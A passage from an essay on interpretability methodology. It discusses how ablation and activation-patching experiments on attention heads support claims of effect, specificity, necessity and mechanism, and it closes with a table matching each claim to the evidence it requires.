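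*How to use and interpret activation patching* similarly distinguishes exploratory experiments, which look for a circuit, from confirmatory ones, which check a circuit already proposed. Huang's larger run, planned in advance, shows that such checks can count against a claim, since it weakened the case that the five heads matter for copying in particular. Madasu and colleagues' location heads also fit this defence fairly well, since their labels came from text descriptions and implied which dataset should show a drop in performance.

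### Which claims need which evidence

*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests what more ambitious claims of necessity require. Its own claim is unusually well supported, though it is about connections instead of whole heads. Removing the 20 highest-ranked connections lowered the paper's measure of how well the model's original behaviour survives to below 0.1 in every model tested. Removing other sets of 20 did no comparable damage, and a search for a backup circuit found no strong candidate.

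*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) asks for several results together to support a claim about mechanism. Inserting the activity should restore the behaviour, removing it should destroy the behaviour, a simpler circuit should be able to take over, and all this should hold on new examples. The simpler circuit is especially valuable because if a plain rule for doing X can replace the heads and the model works as before, it is reasonable to say the heads do X.

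Every later claim in the table below also requires the evidence in the first two rows. The evidence in the third row isn't required for all of them, because a head can be necessary for a task without being specific to it.

| Claim about the heads | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| They have an effect | A drop larger than the sampling error, on examples that played no part in choosing the heads, with a hook that changes only those heads |
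| They matter more than comparable heads | A larger drop than from nearly all of at least 19 random sets with the same number of heads per layer and the same replacement |
| They matter for this task in particular | A second task that suffers less from their removal and more from the removal of another set, with scores that have room to fall on both |
| They are necessary | Performance at the level of guessing under several replacements, including the least harmful constant, while comparison sets leave most of it intact and a search finds no other set that can do the task |
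| They compute X | Restoration when their outputs are inserted elsewhere, loss of the effect when they cannot read what X requires, errors of the kind predicted beforehand, and normal performance when a simple rule for X replaces them |
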